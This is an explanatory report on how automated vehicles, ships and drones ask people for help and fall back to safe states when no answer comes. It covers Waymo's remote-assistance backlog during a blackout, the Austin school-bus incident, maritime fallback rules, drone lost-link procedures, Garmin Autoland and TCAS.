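| Calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo | 31 | California State Assembly |
| Time one dispatcher spent on hold | 53 minutes | KQED |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Delay to one ambulance | 40 minutes | SFCTA |

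KQED and SFCTA both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, whereas the Assembly paper counts stops. The Assembly's version is more plausible, because 1,500 cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000. If each long stop happened at a different dark signal, about one crossing in five involved a long wait. The cars could evidently handle most dark signals, so the weak point was the supply of human answers.

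The surge also delayed calls on the hotline that emergency services use to reach Waymo. Firefighters can phone the company to have a stalled car moved, but they can't always get through, and the remote operators can't always move the car. Emergency crews had to do at least two of the retrievals themselves. Waymo's cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

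Before the state approved Waymo's expansion, San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of driverless taxis stopping and blocking traffic (Fortune, 2025). These incidents gave the city some warning, but they mostly showed what one stranded car could do, not what would happen if hundreds needed help in the same hour.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had revised its response to outages, given its hotline staff more training, improved its staffing for major incidents and introduced a triage system for urgent problems. It would not say how many extra people it had hired for surges.

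### How a backlog forms

Waymo has not published how many requests it received each minute, so the figures in this example are invented, except for the 70 remote operators that KQED reports. If each operator takes 30 seconds to handle a request, the 70 together clear 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The next car to join waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140) for those ahead of it to clear.

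The result depends heavily on whether demand is above or below 140:

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | A few | A few seconds |
| 160 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 280 | 1,400 | 10 minutes |

A company could receive 130 requests a minute for months, answer nearly all of them within seconds and conclude that it had plenty of staff. An increase of less than a quarter would then leave 200 cars waiting after ten minutes. The queue also outlasts the surge. If demand falls from 200 requests a minute to 100, the agents shorten the queue by only 40 cars a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting cars.

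### Why average demand is misleading

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in Phoenix or a fallen branch in Los Angeles. If 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes on average, the agents get about 100 a minute. A busy minute in one city tends to coincide with a quiet one somewhere else, so chance variation would rarely take the total below 80 or above 120, which 70 agents can handle easily.

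If the traffic lights fail in a city with 600 of those cars, and each starts to send a request every five minutes, together they send 120 requests a minute. The 2,400 cars elsewhere still send 80, which brings the total to 200, the same as in the queue example. Total demand doubles even though only one car in five is affected.

If the agents answer requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities must wait too. With these figures, the queue would level off at about 520 cars and a wait of a little under four minutes, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. Around half of the queued cars would be in cities where the lights still worked.

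Staffing based on average demand fails here because the requests are not independent. A flood, a faulty software update or a mobile network failure can give hundreds of cars the same problem in the same minute. Each request may also take longer to answer because the situation is unfamiliar. If agents needed 60 seconds per request, their capacity would fall to 70 requests a minute, which is too low even for an ordinary day.

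### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick reply isn't enough if the reply is wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this state. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the following sequence:

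1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

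Nobody crashed, and five of the six vehicles that broke the law had human drivers. But the Waymo car had already correctly stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent a specific question to someone who could answer it. Without an answer, it would probably have stayed stopped for longer, which would have been safer.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The question's wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have made it easier to tell which part of the car's assessment the assistant rejected.

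Software designers could also have the car treat an assistant's answer as evidence rather than as an instruction. Suppose that cars meet 1,000 buses and correctly estimate a 90% chance that each bus's signals are active. The signals are on in 900 cases and off in 100. If assistants make mistakes 2% of the time, they wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 cases and correctly answer "No" in 98 of the 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong, which is far too many when children may be crossing.

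Asking a second assistant, who doesn't know the first answer, would cut the proportion of wrong answers to about 0.4% if the two make mistakes independently. They may not, since both could be looking at the same unclear image. A second opinion also takes another 30 seconds of someone's time, which makes a backlog more likely. Asking for one makes sense only when the first answer contradicts the car's assessment and a mistake could injure someone.

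Better driving software alone would not have prevented this error. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the recall followed reports from Austin's school district of at least 19 violations around its buses, and the incidents continued. The magazine also reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

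### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can look after, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) based it on how long a machine can work without attention and how long the person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = (time without attention + time with attention) ÷ time with attention

If a taxi can drive for 29.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person could in theory support 60 taxis. If it can drive for only 4.5 minutes, as in the imagined blackout, the number falls to 10. A fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 operators has about 43 cars per operator. That would be comfortably below the limit on the ordinary day in the example, but well above it if the whole fleet were in a blackout.

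Waymo's real ratio of cars to workers is uncertain. According to SFCTA, the company declined to give it at the hearing. KQED's figure of 70 workers could be everyone Waymo employs for this work or only those on duty at one time. If it is the total, and each person works 40 hours a week, an average of about 17 would be on duty at a time, each responsible for 180 cars.

The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time that simulated drones spent waiting, their estimates of how many drones one operator could control fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting arose because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't realise a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. An alert that clearly identifies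 the machine in trouble should reduce this loss, but the operator still has to work out what is happening.

Experiments also suggest that performance can drop quite suddenly as the number of machines rises. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance suffers once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the taxi example, agents who handle 100 of a possible 140 requests a minute are busy 71% of the time. They might already be making more mistakes, even though the company would see almost no queue.

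None of these experiments gives a number of machines per supervisor that a regulator could apply to taxis or ships. Redirecting a missile is a different task from judging whether a bus has its lights on. The number also depends on whether the supervisor watches the machines continuously or responds only when one sends an alert, as Germany's technical supervision may do. The MUNIN project planned for one operator in its shore control centre to monitor about six cargo ships, but it assumed this number rather than measuring it.

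### Several ships in one operations centre

The manning rules in the ship code set no maximum number of ships per operator or per master. The IMO recommends instead that the minimum crew, on board and ashore, be large enough to operate the ship safely, avoid fatigue and respond effectively to emergencies and system failures.

Under paragraph 13.4.2 of the code, a workstation that shows alerts from several ships should be able to group them by ship and delegate the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. Suppose an operator is supervising four ships when a fire breaks out on one. The operator can keep that ship's alerts and pass the others to colleagues. Grouping makes this quicker, because the operator doesn't have to sort through a single list to find which alerts belong to which ship.

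Under paragraph 13.4.3, when an alarm sounds for an emergency such as a fire, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. If the same person is master of several ships, this implies that somebody else must be ready to take over the others. The code allows command to pass from one master to another during a voyage, but recommends giving the new master enough time to understand the situation first. A company therefore needs a reserve of qualified people who already know the ships fairly well.

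Operators can delegate machines only to colleagues who have capacity to spare. If three operators watch four ships each and one has to concentrate on a fire aboard one ship, the other two can take over that operator's other three ships, leaving them with five or six each. But if all twelve ships lose their satellite signal at once, every operator will be too busy to take over a colleague's ships.

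The IMO seems to have had such events in mind in paragraph 13.4.4, which recommends classifying abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms. A lost satellite signal may not be urgent for one ship in mid-ocean, but the same loss on several ships suggests a common cause and could soon overload the centre. Robotaxi companies could copy this sensible rule. If ten cars in one district request help with unlit traffic lights within a minute, the software could alert a manager to a power cut before the queue of requests builds up.

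To follow the rule, the centre's software has to compare alerts across ships, since no single ship can detect that another has the same problem. The rule could also produce false alarms, because two ships in a large fleet will often have minor, unrelated faults at the same time, and the paragraph doesn't specify how similar the conditions must be. An owner could limit the rule to faults of the same type that begin within a few minutes of each other.

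### California's rules on remote staff

California's new rules apply to the remote staff of both test vehicles and commercial services. A company must explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. The rules set no ratio of assistants to cars and no maximum time for answering a request.

They are stricter about who may answer. Assistants must hold a driving licence, be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop, and take only the types of request for which the company has trained and certified them. According to the Assembly paper, a foreign licence counts, so assistants can work abroad. KQED reports that some of Waymo's are in the Philippines, which one city supervisor found hard to justify in an emergency. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. The queue example supports this,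 since an agent nearby would have had just as many cars waiting.

Certifying agents by type of request should improve their answers, but it can slow the response to a surge in requests. If only 20 of 70 agents are certified for questions about traffic signals, the company can clear just 40 of those requests a minute while the other 50 agents have little to do. The company would be prudent to certify every agent for the requests that a blackout or flood is likely to produce.

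The rules do set time limits for communication with the emergency services. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, since 1 July 2026 companies with driverless cars have had to certify that:

- staff who are aware of the vehicle's situation answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds
- emergency crews near a car can reach such staff through its voice link within 30 seconds
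- the company directs its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

The last of these limits could have helped in the blackout, because officials could have cleared the cars from particular areas with one message to Waymo instead of a phone call about each car. But the 30-second limits cover calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars. A company could answer every firefighter promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for an assistant. If it moved assistants to the phones to meet the limits, the cars would wait even longer.

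The reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it obstructed the emergency services and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and moves off once an assistant replies doesn't count. Under this definition, Waymo might have had to report only the roughly 63 retrievals from the blackout, about 4% of the 1,593 long stops.

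The DMV can also find out from a company's safety case, which has to describe when its cars request assistance and how quickly its staff respond. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also notes that the department can now restrict the size of a company's fleet. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, which it rarely did.

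### Fewer requests or more staff

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars ask for help less often at dark signals. The case for this is strong, because its cars crossed thousands of dark junctions safely and probably didn't need many of the confirmations they asked for. An unnecessary request in a fleet also does more harm than a false alarm in a single car, because it delays help for every car behind it in the queue. A threshold for asking that suited a small fleet can therefore be too low for a large one, even if the cars haven't changed.

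Reducing requests also works faster than adding people. In the queue example, cutting demand by 30%, from 200 requests a minute to 140, stops the queue from growing. Doing this with staffing alone would take 100 agents instead of 70, all at their desks when the surge began. If the 30 extra agents arrived ten minutes late, they would only hold the queue at 600. Clearing it within another ten minutes would take 60 extra agents instead of 30.

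However, some requests are necessary. The car in Austin was right to stop and treat the situation as uncertain, and a car designed to send fewer requests might have driven past the bus without sending one. Waymo's update is also specific to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause. San Francisco officials have kept asking about disruptions since the hearing, and KQED reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had submitted an inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

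The best argument for requiring reserve staff is that, with the right training, they can help whatever the cause. Waymo told the hearing that it analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of assistants to match. That may work for predictable peaks such as a concert or a holiday, but a substation fire comes without warning. A company also has little financial reason to pay people to wait for an event that may come once a year, particularly since much of the harm from a blocked street falls on other road users. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the requirement.

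A third option is to share one answer with many cars. Once an assistant has confirmed that the lights are out across a district, the company could tell all 600 cars there, and most would no longer need to ask. Waymo's update does something close to this. Sharing the answer would save a great deal of time, but if someone wrongly marked a working set of lights as dark, every car that relied on the message could make the same error. The company should therefore have a second person check the message, and each car should still compare it with what its own cameras show.

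A rule requiring a reserve would work better if it set a result instead of a fixed ratio of staff to cars. A ratio would penalise a company whose cars rarely need help and could be too lenient for one whose cars need it often. For example, California could require a company to show in a drill that if the traffic lights failed across its largest city, its staff would still answer 95% of requests within a minute. The company could meet this with more assistants, fewer requests or shared answers. If it failed the drill, the DMV could limit the number of cars it runs until it passes.

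## What the machine does when no answer comes

The driverless taxis that stalled in San Francisco eventually received answers, but sometimes no answer comes because the driver has fainted or a broken antenna keeps a ship from sending its request. The machine then has to reach safety without help, and the best way to do so depends partly on why nobody has answered.

### Reasons for silence

The supervisor may fail to notice an alert, may be unable to respond to it, or may never receive it. The machine gets no answer in any of these cases, but other evidence can help to tell them apart:

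| What has gone wrong | Evidence available to the machine | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor hasn't noticed | A camera shows open eyes turned away from the road, or a workstation confirms that it displayed an alert that nobody has acknowledged | A stronger alert, a different sense or another person |
| The supervisor can't respond | The seat is empty, or the eyes stay closed | Another person, or the fallback state |
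| The message hasn't arrived | The workstation returns no receipt, or regular test signals stop | Another communication channel, or the fallback state |

For cars, UN Regulation 157 makes little use of evidence that the driver is absent once a transition demand has begun. The car issues a demand when the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second. It then normally waits ten seconds for a response, as it would if the driver were in the seat reading a book. The wait gives a driver who is present time to respond if the seat sensor is faulty.

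In the ship code, the IMO recommends that an unacknowledged fire alarm automatically set off a secondary alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship. The secondary alarm can reach other people if the first recipient has collapsed.

An acknowledgement can also get lost on its way back. If a master ashore confirms an alert and the link fails before the confirmation reaches the ship, the ship receives no reply, just as if the alert had never arrived. It should begin its fallback but keep accepting commands, in case the master is already acting.

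To check the link, engineers can have the two ends exchange a short signal at regular intervals. Suppose a remote operations centre sends one every second, and one in 20 gets lost at random. If the ship treats three missing signals in a row as a lost link, it will wrongly declare the link lost about once every 2.3 hours on average. Waiting for six adds three seconds of delay but reduces these errors to about one every two years. Real losses come in clusters, for example when a bridge blocks the antenna, so the designer would need measurements from the actual route.

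### How an automated car stops itself

Paragraph 5.5 of Regulation 157 requires the minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a standstill unless the driver takes over first. The car must stop where doing so reduces the risk most. Depending on the circumstances, that could be a hard shoulder, an area beside the road, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in.

Suppose a driver faints on a motorway with a hard shoulder, and the car itself has no fault:

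| Time | What the car does | What other road users see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues a transition demand and keeps driving | Nothing unusual, except perhaps a lower speed |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the manoeuvre and slows down | Hazard warning lights |
| 13 seconds at the earliest, in most cases | Begins to change lanes towards the hard shoulder | A direction indicator instead of the hazard lights |
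| After the lane change | Slows to a standstill | Hazard lights again |
| At standstill | Switches the automated system off and stays where it is | Hazard lights, until someone turns them off |

The car may briefly brake harder than its usual limit of 4 m/s² to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. It must signal the manoeuvre to the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration. An attentive driver can still take over by grasping the wheel.

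The car may change lanes only if doing so reduces the risk to its occupants and other road users. It may change lanes within the first three seconds if the hard shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes the change necessary, or if the change would be no more critical than an ordinary one.

United Nations rules let the car disturb traffic behind it more during a minimal risk manoeuvre than during an ordinary lane change, so that it can get out of the way. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s² or leave a gap shorter than the distance the car travels in one second. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the minimum gap falls to the distance travelled in half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

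If its sensors detect nobody behind, the car must still allow for a fast vehicle just beyond their range. In an ordinary lane on a road with a 130 km/h limit, it has to assume that this vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h. A car still travelling at 130 km/h would then need about 31 metres of clear road behind it to move into a slower lane. Braking first at 4 m/s² for three seconds would slow it to 87 km/h and increase that distance to about 76 metres. A car that has to change lanes should therefore brake only gently until it has finished the manoeuvre.

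Once the car has stopped, it must not drive off without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine next starts. Paragraph 5.5 doesn't require the car to call for help, although an unconscious driver may need an ambulance.

### The danger of stopping in a traffic lane

A car may be unable to leave its lane safely because the hard shoulder is missing or full, the traffic is too dense, or the failure that started the manoeuvre has disabled the rear sensors. Regulation 157 then requires the car to stop in its lane.

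Drivers on a motorway don't expect a stationary car. A driver who approaches one at 130 km/h, takes two seconds to recognise that it has stopped, and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 181 metres to stop. If a bend limits their view to 150 metres, they will hit the car at almost 70 km/h. At 60 km/h, the same driver could stop in 56 metres. This difference helps to explain why the United Nations allows a system to operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Systems limited to 60 km/h are useful mainly in traffic jams, where the vehicles behind are slow too.

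A car that is working normally but gets no response from its driver has little need to stop quickly. The regulation sets a maximum braking rate but no minimum. From 130 km/h, a car braking at only 1 m/s² takes about 650 metres to stop, four times as far as at the maximum rate, and that may be enough to get past a bend or reach a lay-by. After a brake or sensor failure, continuing to drive may be more dangerous than stopping in the lane. The fallback should therefore depend on what has failed, which the regulation's wording allows.

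### Degraded states, fallback states and contingency plans at sea

A ship can rarely just pull over. In sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the ship code, the IMO sets out a sequence of responses, which could work like this for a ship that navigates itself:

| Stage | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Something departs from normal, but the ship can stay within its operational envelope | The radar fails on a clear day, and the ship continues more slowly using its cameras |
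| Fallback state | The ship can no longer stay within its envelope | Fog comes down, and the ship stops and holds its position with its thrusters |
| Contingency plan | The ship's condition goes beyond what a fallback state covers | The thrusters fail near a shoal, and the master calls for tugs while the ship drops its anchor |

The owner has to define each fallback state in advance, including how the ship enters it, stays in it safely and recovers from it. Each state should be testable and should not create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have several independent fallback states available at any time in normal operation. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists the fallback states, the conditions for entering each one and any order of preference.

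A contingency plan is part of the company's emergency procedures, and people may need to adapt it to events. The distinction between this plan and the ship's automatic response matters because the flag state can test in advance how a ship holds its position, but not how soon a tug will arrive.

Under paragraph 8.4.5, the ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators both when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains in one. The continuing notice is useful when an operator comes on duty an hour after the ship has stopped. But if the ship entered the state because its link failed, it may be unable to send the notice ashore.

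### When the link weakens

Communication links often deteriorate before they fail, which gives the ship a chance to report before losing contact. In chapter 17 of the code, the IMO recommends ranking data in advance, so that the most important data still get through when capacity falls. The link should also keep its full capacity after any single failure.

Suppose a ship normally sends 20 megabits per second: 16 of video, 3 of radar images and 1 of everything else, including alerts, positions and replies to commands. If bad weather cuts the capacity to 4 megabits per second, the ship can stop the video and keep the rest. If the capacity falls to 0.2, only alerts, positions and the exchange of commands may fit. The operator could still order a turn, but couldn't see what the ship would be turning towards. The owner might reserve some capacity for an occasional still image, or set the ship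 to enter its fallback state before the radar images stop.

The code leaves the ranking to the concept of operations and recommends separate connectivity requirements for each phase of a voyage. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 370 metres in a minute without contact, which is trivial in mid-ocean but could put it aground in a harbour entrance. The ship and the centre should monitor the link against these requirements and act when it falls short, if necessary by putting the ship into a fallback state.

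A working link is dangerous if an intruder has compromised the centre, so the code recommends shutting off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then wait in a fallback state until a secure centre can reconnect, unless someone can take control from elsewhere, such as on board.

### Where a ship can drift or anchor

Stopping the engines or dropping the anchor seems an obvious fallback, but whether it is safe depends on where the ship is:

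| Waters | If the ship drifts | If the ship anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | It may meet nothing for days, though it can roll heavily in large waves | The water is too deep |
| Sheltered coast | Wind and current may carry it ashore within hours | It is usually safe if the seabed holds the anchor |
| Busy strait | It moves across the paths of other ships | It becomes an obstacle in the traffic lane |
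| Narrow channel | It may run aground within minutes | It may swing across the channel |

If the wind pushes a ship at 1.5 knots towards a shoal 3 nautical miles away, the ship will get there in two hours, so a tug that needs four hours would arrive too late. The ship may also be unable to anchor, because if it has 275 metres of chain and needs a length five times the depth, it can anchor in at most 55 metres of water.

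The code's suggested limits for the operational envelope include water depth, current and the number of other ships nearby. An owner could use them to divide a route into sections, each with its own fallback. The ship might drift in the ocean, anchor off the coast, or continue slowly to the far end of a strait before stopping. Continuing requires working engines, steering and sensors, so it suits a lost link better than a power failure.

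### Drones that lose their link

An aircraft can't stop to wait for its pilot. A drone's control link carries commands up and information about the aircraft down, and the FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) counts the link as lost if either direction fails. This makes sense because a pilot who can send commands but can't see their effect is not really in control.

According to the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of its instructions to air traffic controllers, operators program the drone's flight management system in advance with a procedure to follow if the link fails, and tie that procedure to the flight plan. The notes in the FAA's *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* say the procedure should include at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the drone will circle, how people will communicate, and places to end the flight if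 recovery isn't feasible.

A drone that loses contact might hold its course for two minutes in case the link returns, then climb to 6,000 feet, circle over a lake for half an hour and fly to a landing site. The procedure has to change as the flight goes on, because a drone that loses contact ten miles from its destination should not turn round and cross a busy region to get home.

The drone can also set its transponder, which replies to air traffic radar, to the code 7400. A controller who sees this code looks up the drone's procedure and coordinates with others to let the drone carry it out. If the drone departs from the procedure, the controller treats it as a possible emergency. Nobody can instruct the drone in the meantime, so controllers must know where it will go in order to move other aircraft out of its way. Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces the FAA definition, which states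 that the aircraft will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver".

When the FAA introduced code 7400, it warned that some drones would still transmit 7600, the code for radio failure. That code is less informative because a conventional aircraft with a failed radio still has a pilot on board who can look out for traffic. The UK has also adopted 7400, but it was not yet a worldwide standard when Flightradar24 published *Squawk 7400*. RTCA has published guidance on lost links, DO-400, but the FAA must formally consider it before it can become official, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

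### The automatic landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, near Denver. It was the first emergency in which the system flew and landed an aircraft from start to finish. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* explains that anyone on board can start the system with a red button. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot appears incapacitated.

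Two pilots were flying the aircraft from Aspen without passengers. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the aircraft first makes an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, then begins the landing sequence if the pilots don't intervene.

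Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and flew the aircraft there. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation" in a synthetic voice, along with the aircraft's position, the runway and the expected landing time, which was 19 minutes away. The controller closed the airport to other traffic, and the aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

The operator later said that the pilots had not been incapacitated. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* that both were alert throughout. The operator told King Air Magazine that the pilots had deliberately left the system on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but AvBrief also cites a local report that neither man needed medical treatment.

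Autoland acted reasonably, although its report was inaccurate. At 23,000 feet, people without oxygen can lose the ability to fly within minutes, so the aircraft should land itself if the pilots don't intervene after a loss of pressure. But two conscious pilots might also not intervene, because they have chosen to leave the system alone. The message "No pilot response after loss of cabin pressure" would have been accurate and would still have given the controller reason to clear the runway.

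Repeated false reports of incapacitation could lead controllers and rescue crews to take real ones less seriously. The operator also called the system all-or-nothing. A button that let the pilots report that they were conscious but wanted the landing to continue would have removed the ambiguity.

### Keeping the fallback independent

Autoland needed no reply from the pilots or the controller, and a lost-link procedure needs no command from the ground. Both follow the design rule that a fallback must not depend on the channel whose failure triggers it.

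Suppose a control link fails once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 100,000 hours. If the fallback needs a command over the same link, it fails whenever the link does, which is once in 1,000 hours.

On 4 July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram drone just over a minute after it took off for a display at Goodwood Aerodrome in England, according to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The drone was designed to level itself but keep its last throttle setting if its link failed. It had no satellite positioning and could not return by itself. A colleague operated a "kill switch" meant to stop the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights waiting to land at Gatwick, until its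 battery ran out. It fell in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so it was partly independent of the control link. But it cut power to the motors only if a radio command reached the drone. It also sent no signal back, so the crew couldn't tell whether its link was working until they needed it.

One remedy would be to reverse the logic, so that the drone cuts its motors unless it keeps receiving a signal. That follows the design rule, but a moment's interference could drop the 95-kilogram drone on the audience. A safer design would have the drone hover after a short loss of signal, land if the loss continued, and cut its motors only if it was about to leave its permitted area. To do this, the drone would need to measure its own position.

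The event that triggers a fallback can also disable it through a hidden dependency. A drone that uses satellite navigation to follow its lost-link route may be unable to do so if jamming blocks both the navigation signal and the control link. To stop itself after a brake failure, a car needs a second braking system that the same fault can't disable. The IMO recommends that a ship's safeguards consist mainly of independent layers and allow for events that affect several systems at once.

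The code is weaker on anchors. It recommends that a ship's anchoring equipment can be activated "autonomously or remotely" in a fallback state. An owner could choose remote activation alone, which would not work if the ship had entered that state because it lost its communications link.

The machine also needs an independent channel to report that it has started a fallback. A drone's transponder can signal a lost link to controllers because it doesn't use that link. A ship could send a short message through a different satellite network, or broadcast it by radio to nearby vessels. If every channel fails, the remote operations centre can treat the ship's silence as the alert and use the predefined fallback to work out where the ship should be.

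A test with everything working may not reveal that a safety feature depends on something else that can fail. The Goodwood crew tested the kill switch before the flight, and it worked. If a fallback is supposed to survive a lost link, engineers should switch off the transmitter and check that the machine still reaches its fallback state.

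## Who decides after the report

Once a machine has reported a danger, either the human or the machine has to choose a response and carry it out. Designers can divide that work in five main ways:

| Arrangement | Time the human needs before the machine or human must act | Result if the human does nothing | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform only | Enough to notice, understand, choose a response and carry it out | No action | The human misses the alert or chooses badly |
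| Wait for consent | Enough to understand the machine's plan and judge it | No action | The answer comes too late, or the human approves without checking |
| Act unless vetoed | Enough to judge the plan and object | The machine carries out its plan | A bad plan goes ahead because nobody objected in time |
| Instruct the human | A few seconds, if the human has practised | No action | The human disobeys, misunderstands or gets a conflicting instruction |
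| Act and then report | None | The machine has already acted | A false alarm leads directly to a wrong action |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, waiting for consent is level 5, acting unless vetoed is level 6, and acting before reporting is level 7.

Consent and veto systems can send the same message and propose the same plan, but if the supervisor doesn't answer, a consent system waits and a veto system acts. Suppose an autonomous ship proposes a turn to avoid a fishing boat six minutes ahead, and its master has left the desk. The ship will hold its course if it needs consent, but turn if it acts unless vetoed. The veto is better here, because an unnecessary turn in open water wastes only a little fuel. But the ship should wait for consent before flooding its engine room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire, because the gas would kill anyone still inside.

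### When the human should take control

A machine should hand over control only if the human, in the seconds that remain, is less likely to fail than the machine is. The human can fail by responding too late or by responding in time and doing the wrong thing. With invented figures for a car that has met an obstacle it can't classify, the comparison looks like this:

| | 3 seconds left | 10 seconds left |
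|---|---|---|
| Driver responds too late | 60% | 3% |
| Driver responds in time but does the wrong thing | 10% | 5% |
| Driver fails in total | 70% | 8% |
| Car fails if it keeps control | 20% | 15% |
| Better choice | Car | Driver |

The driver's figure changes much more than the car's, because people need several seconds to take over and a computer needs a fraction of a second. But if a fault has disabled the car's sensors and the car would fail 90% of the time, even a driver with three seconds is the better choice.

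The car can also keep driving while it waits, as Regulation 157 requires. If the driver responds late, there is then a crash only if the car also fails. With ten seconds left, the total chance of failure falls from 8% to about 5%. With three seconds left, it is 22% (60% of 20%, plus the 10% of drivers who respond wrongly). This is slightly worse than the 20% if the car didn't ask, and the added danger comes from the drivers who do respond.

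Neither probability is easy to measure. Experiments on takeover times show how many drivers respond late, but they reveal much less about how many respond promptly and then steer into another car. The machine's average failure rate is the wrong figure to use, because the machine issues transition demands in situations that are harder than average. A car that fails in one situation in a million overall might fail in one in five of those where it issues a transition demand.

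Each real event also shows only what happened with the driver or the car in control, not what the other would have done. When the driver has taken over, engineers can replay the event in a simulator with the car in control, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted. A car can't do much of this analysis in the last few seconds before a crash, so designers have to decide in advance which kinds of danger the machine should handle and which it should hand over.

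### Instructions from TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners chooses the manoeuvre to avoid a collision but normally leaves the pilot to fly it. It is a backup for when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and works out their distance, height, closing speed and time to closest approach without help from the ground.

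TCAS issues its advisories in two stages:

| | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken message | "Traffic, traffic" | An instruction such as "Climb, climb" |
| Time before closest approach | 20 to 48 seconds | 15 to 35 seconds |
| What the pilots should do | Look for the other aircraft and get ready | Begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds |

TCAS warning times increase with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, they are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. Aircraft routinely fly closer together at lower altitudes, so the same limits would cause too many false alarms there. Within about 1,000 feet of the ground, TCAS gives no resolution advisories. The Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

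If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate. The first to select a climb sends a message that restricts the other to a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. This coordination is the main reason to instruct pilots and not just inform them, since two crews choosing for themselves could easily choose the same direction.

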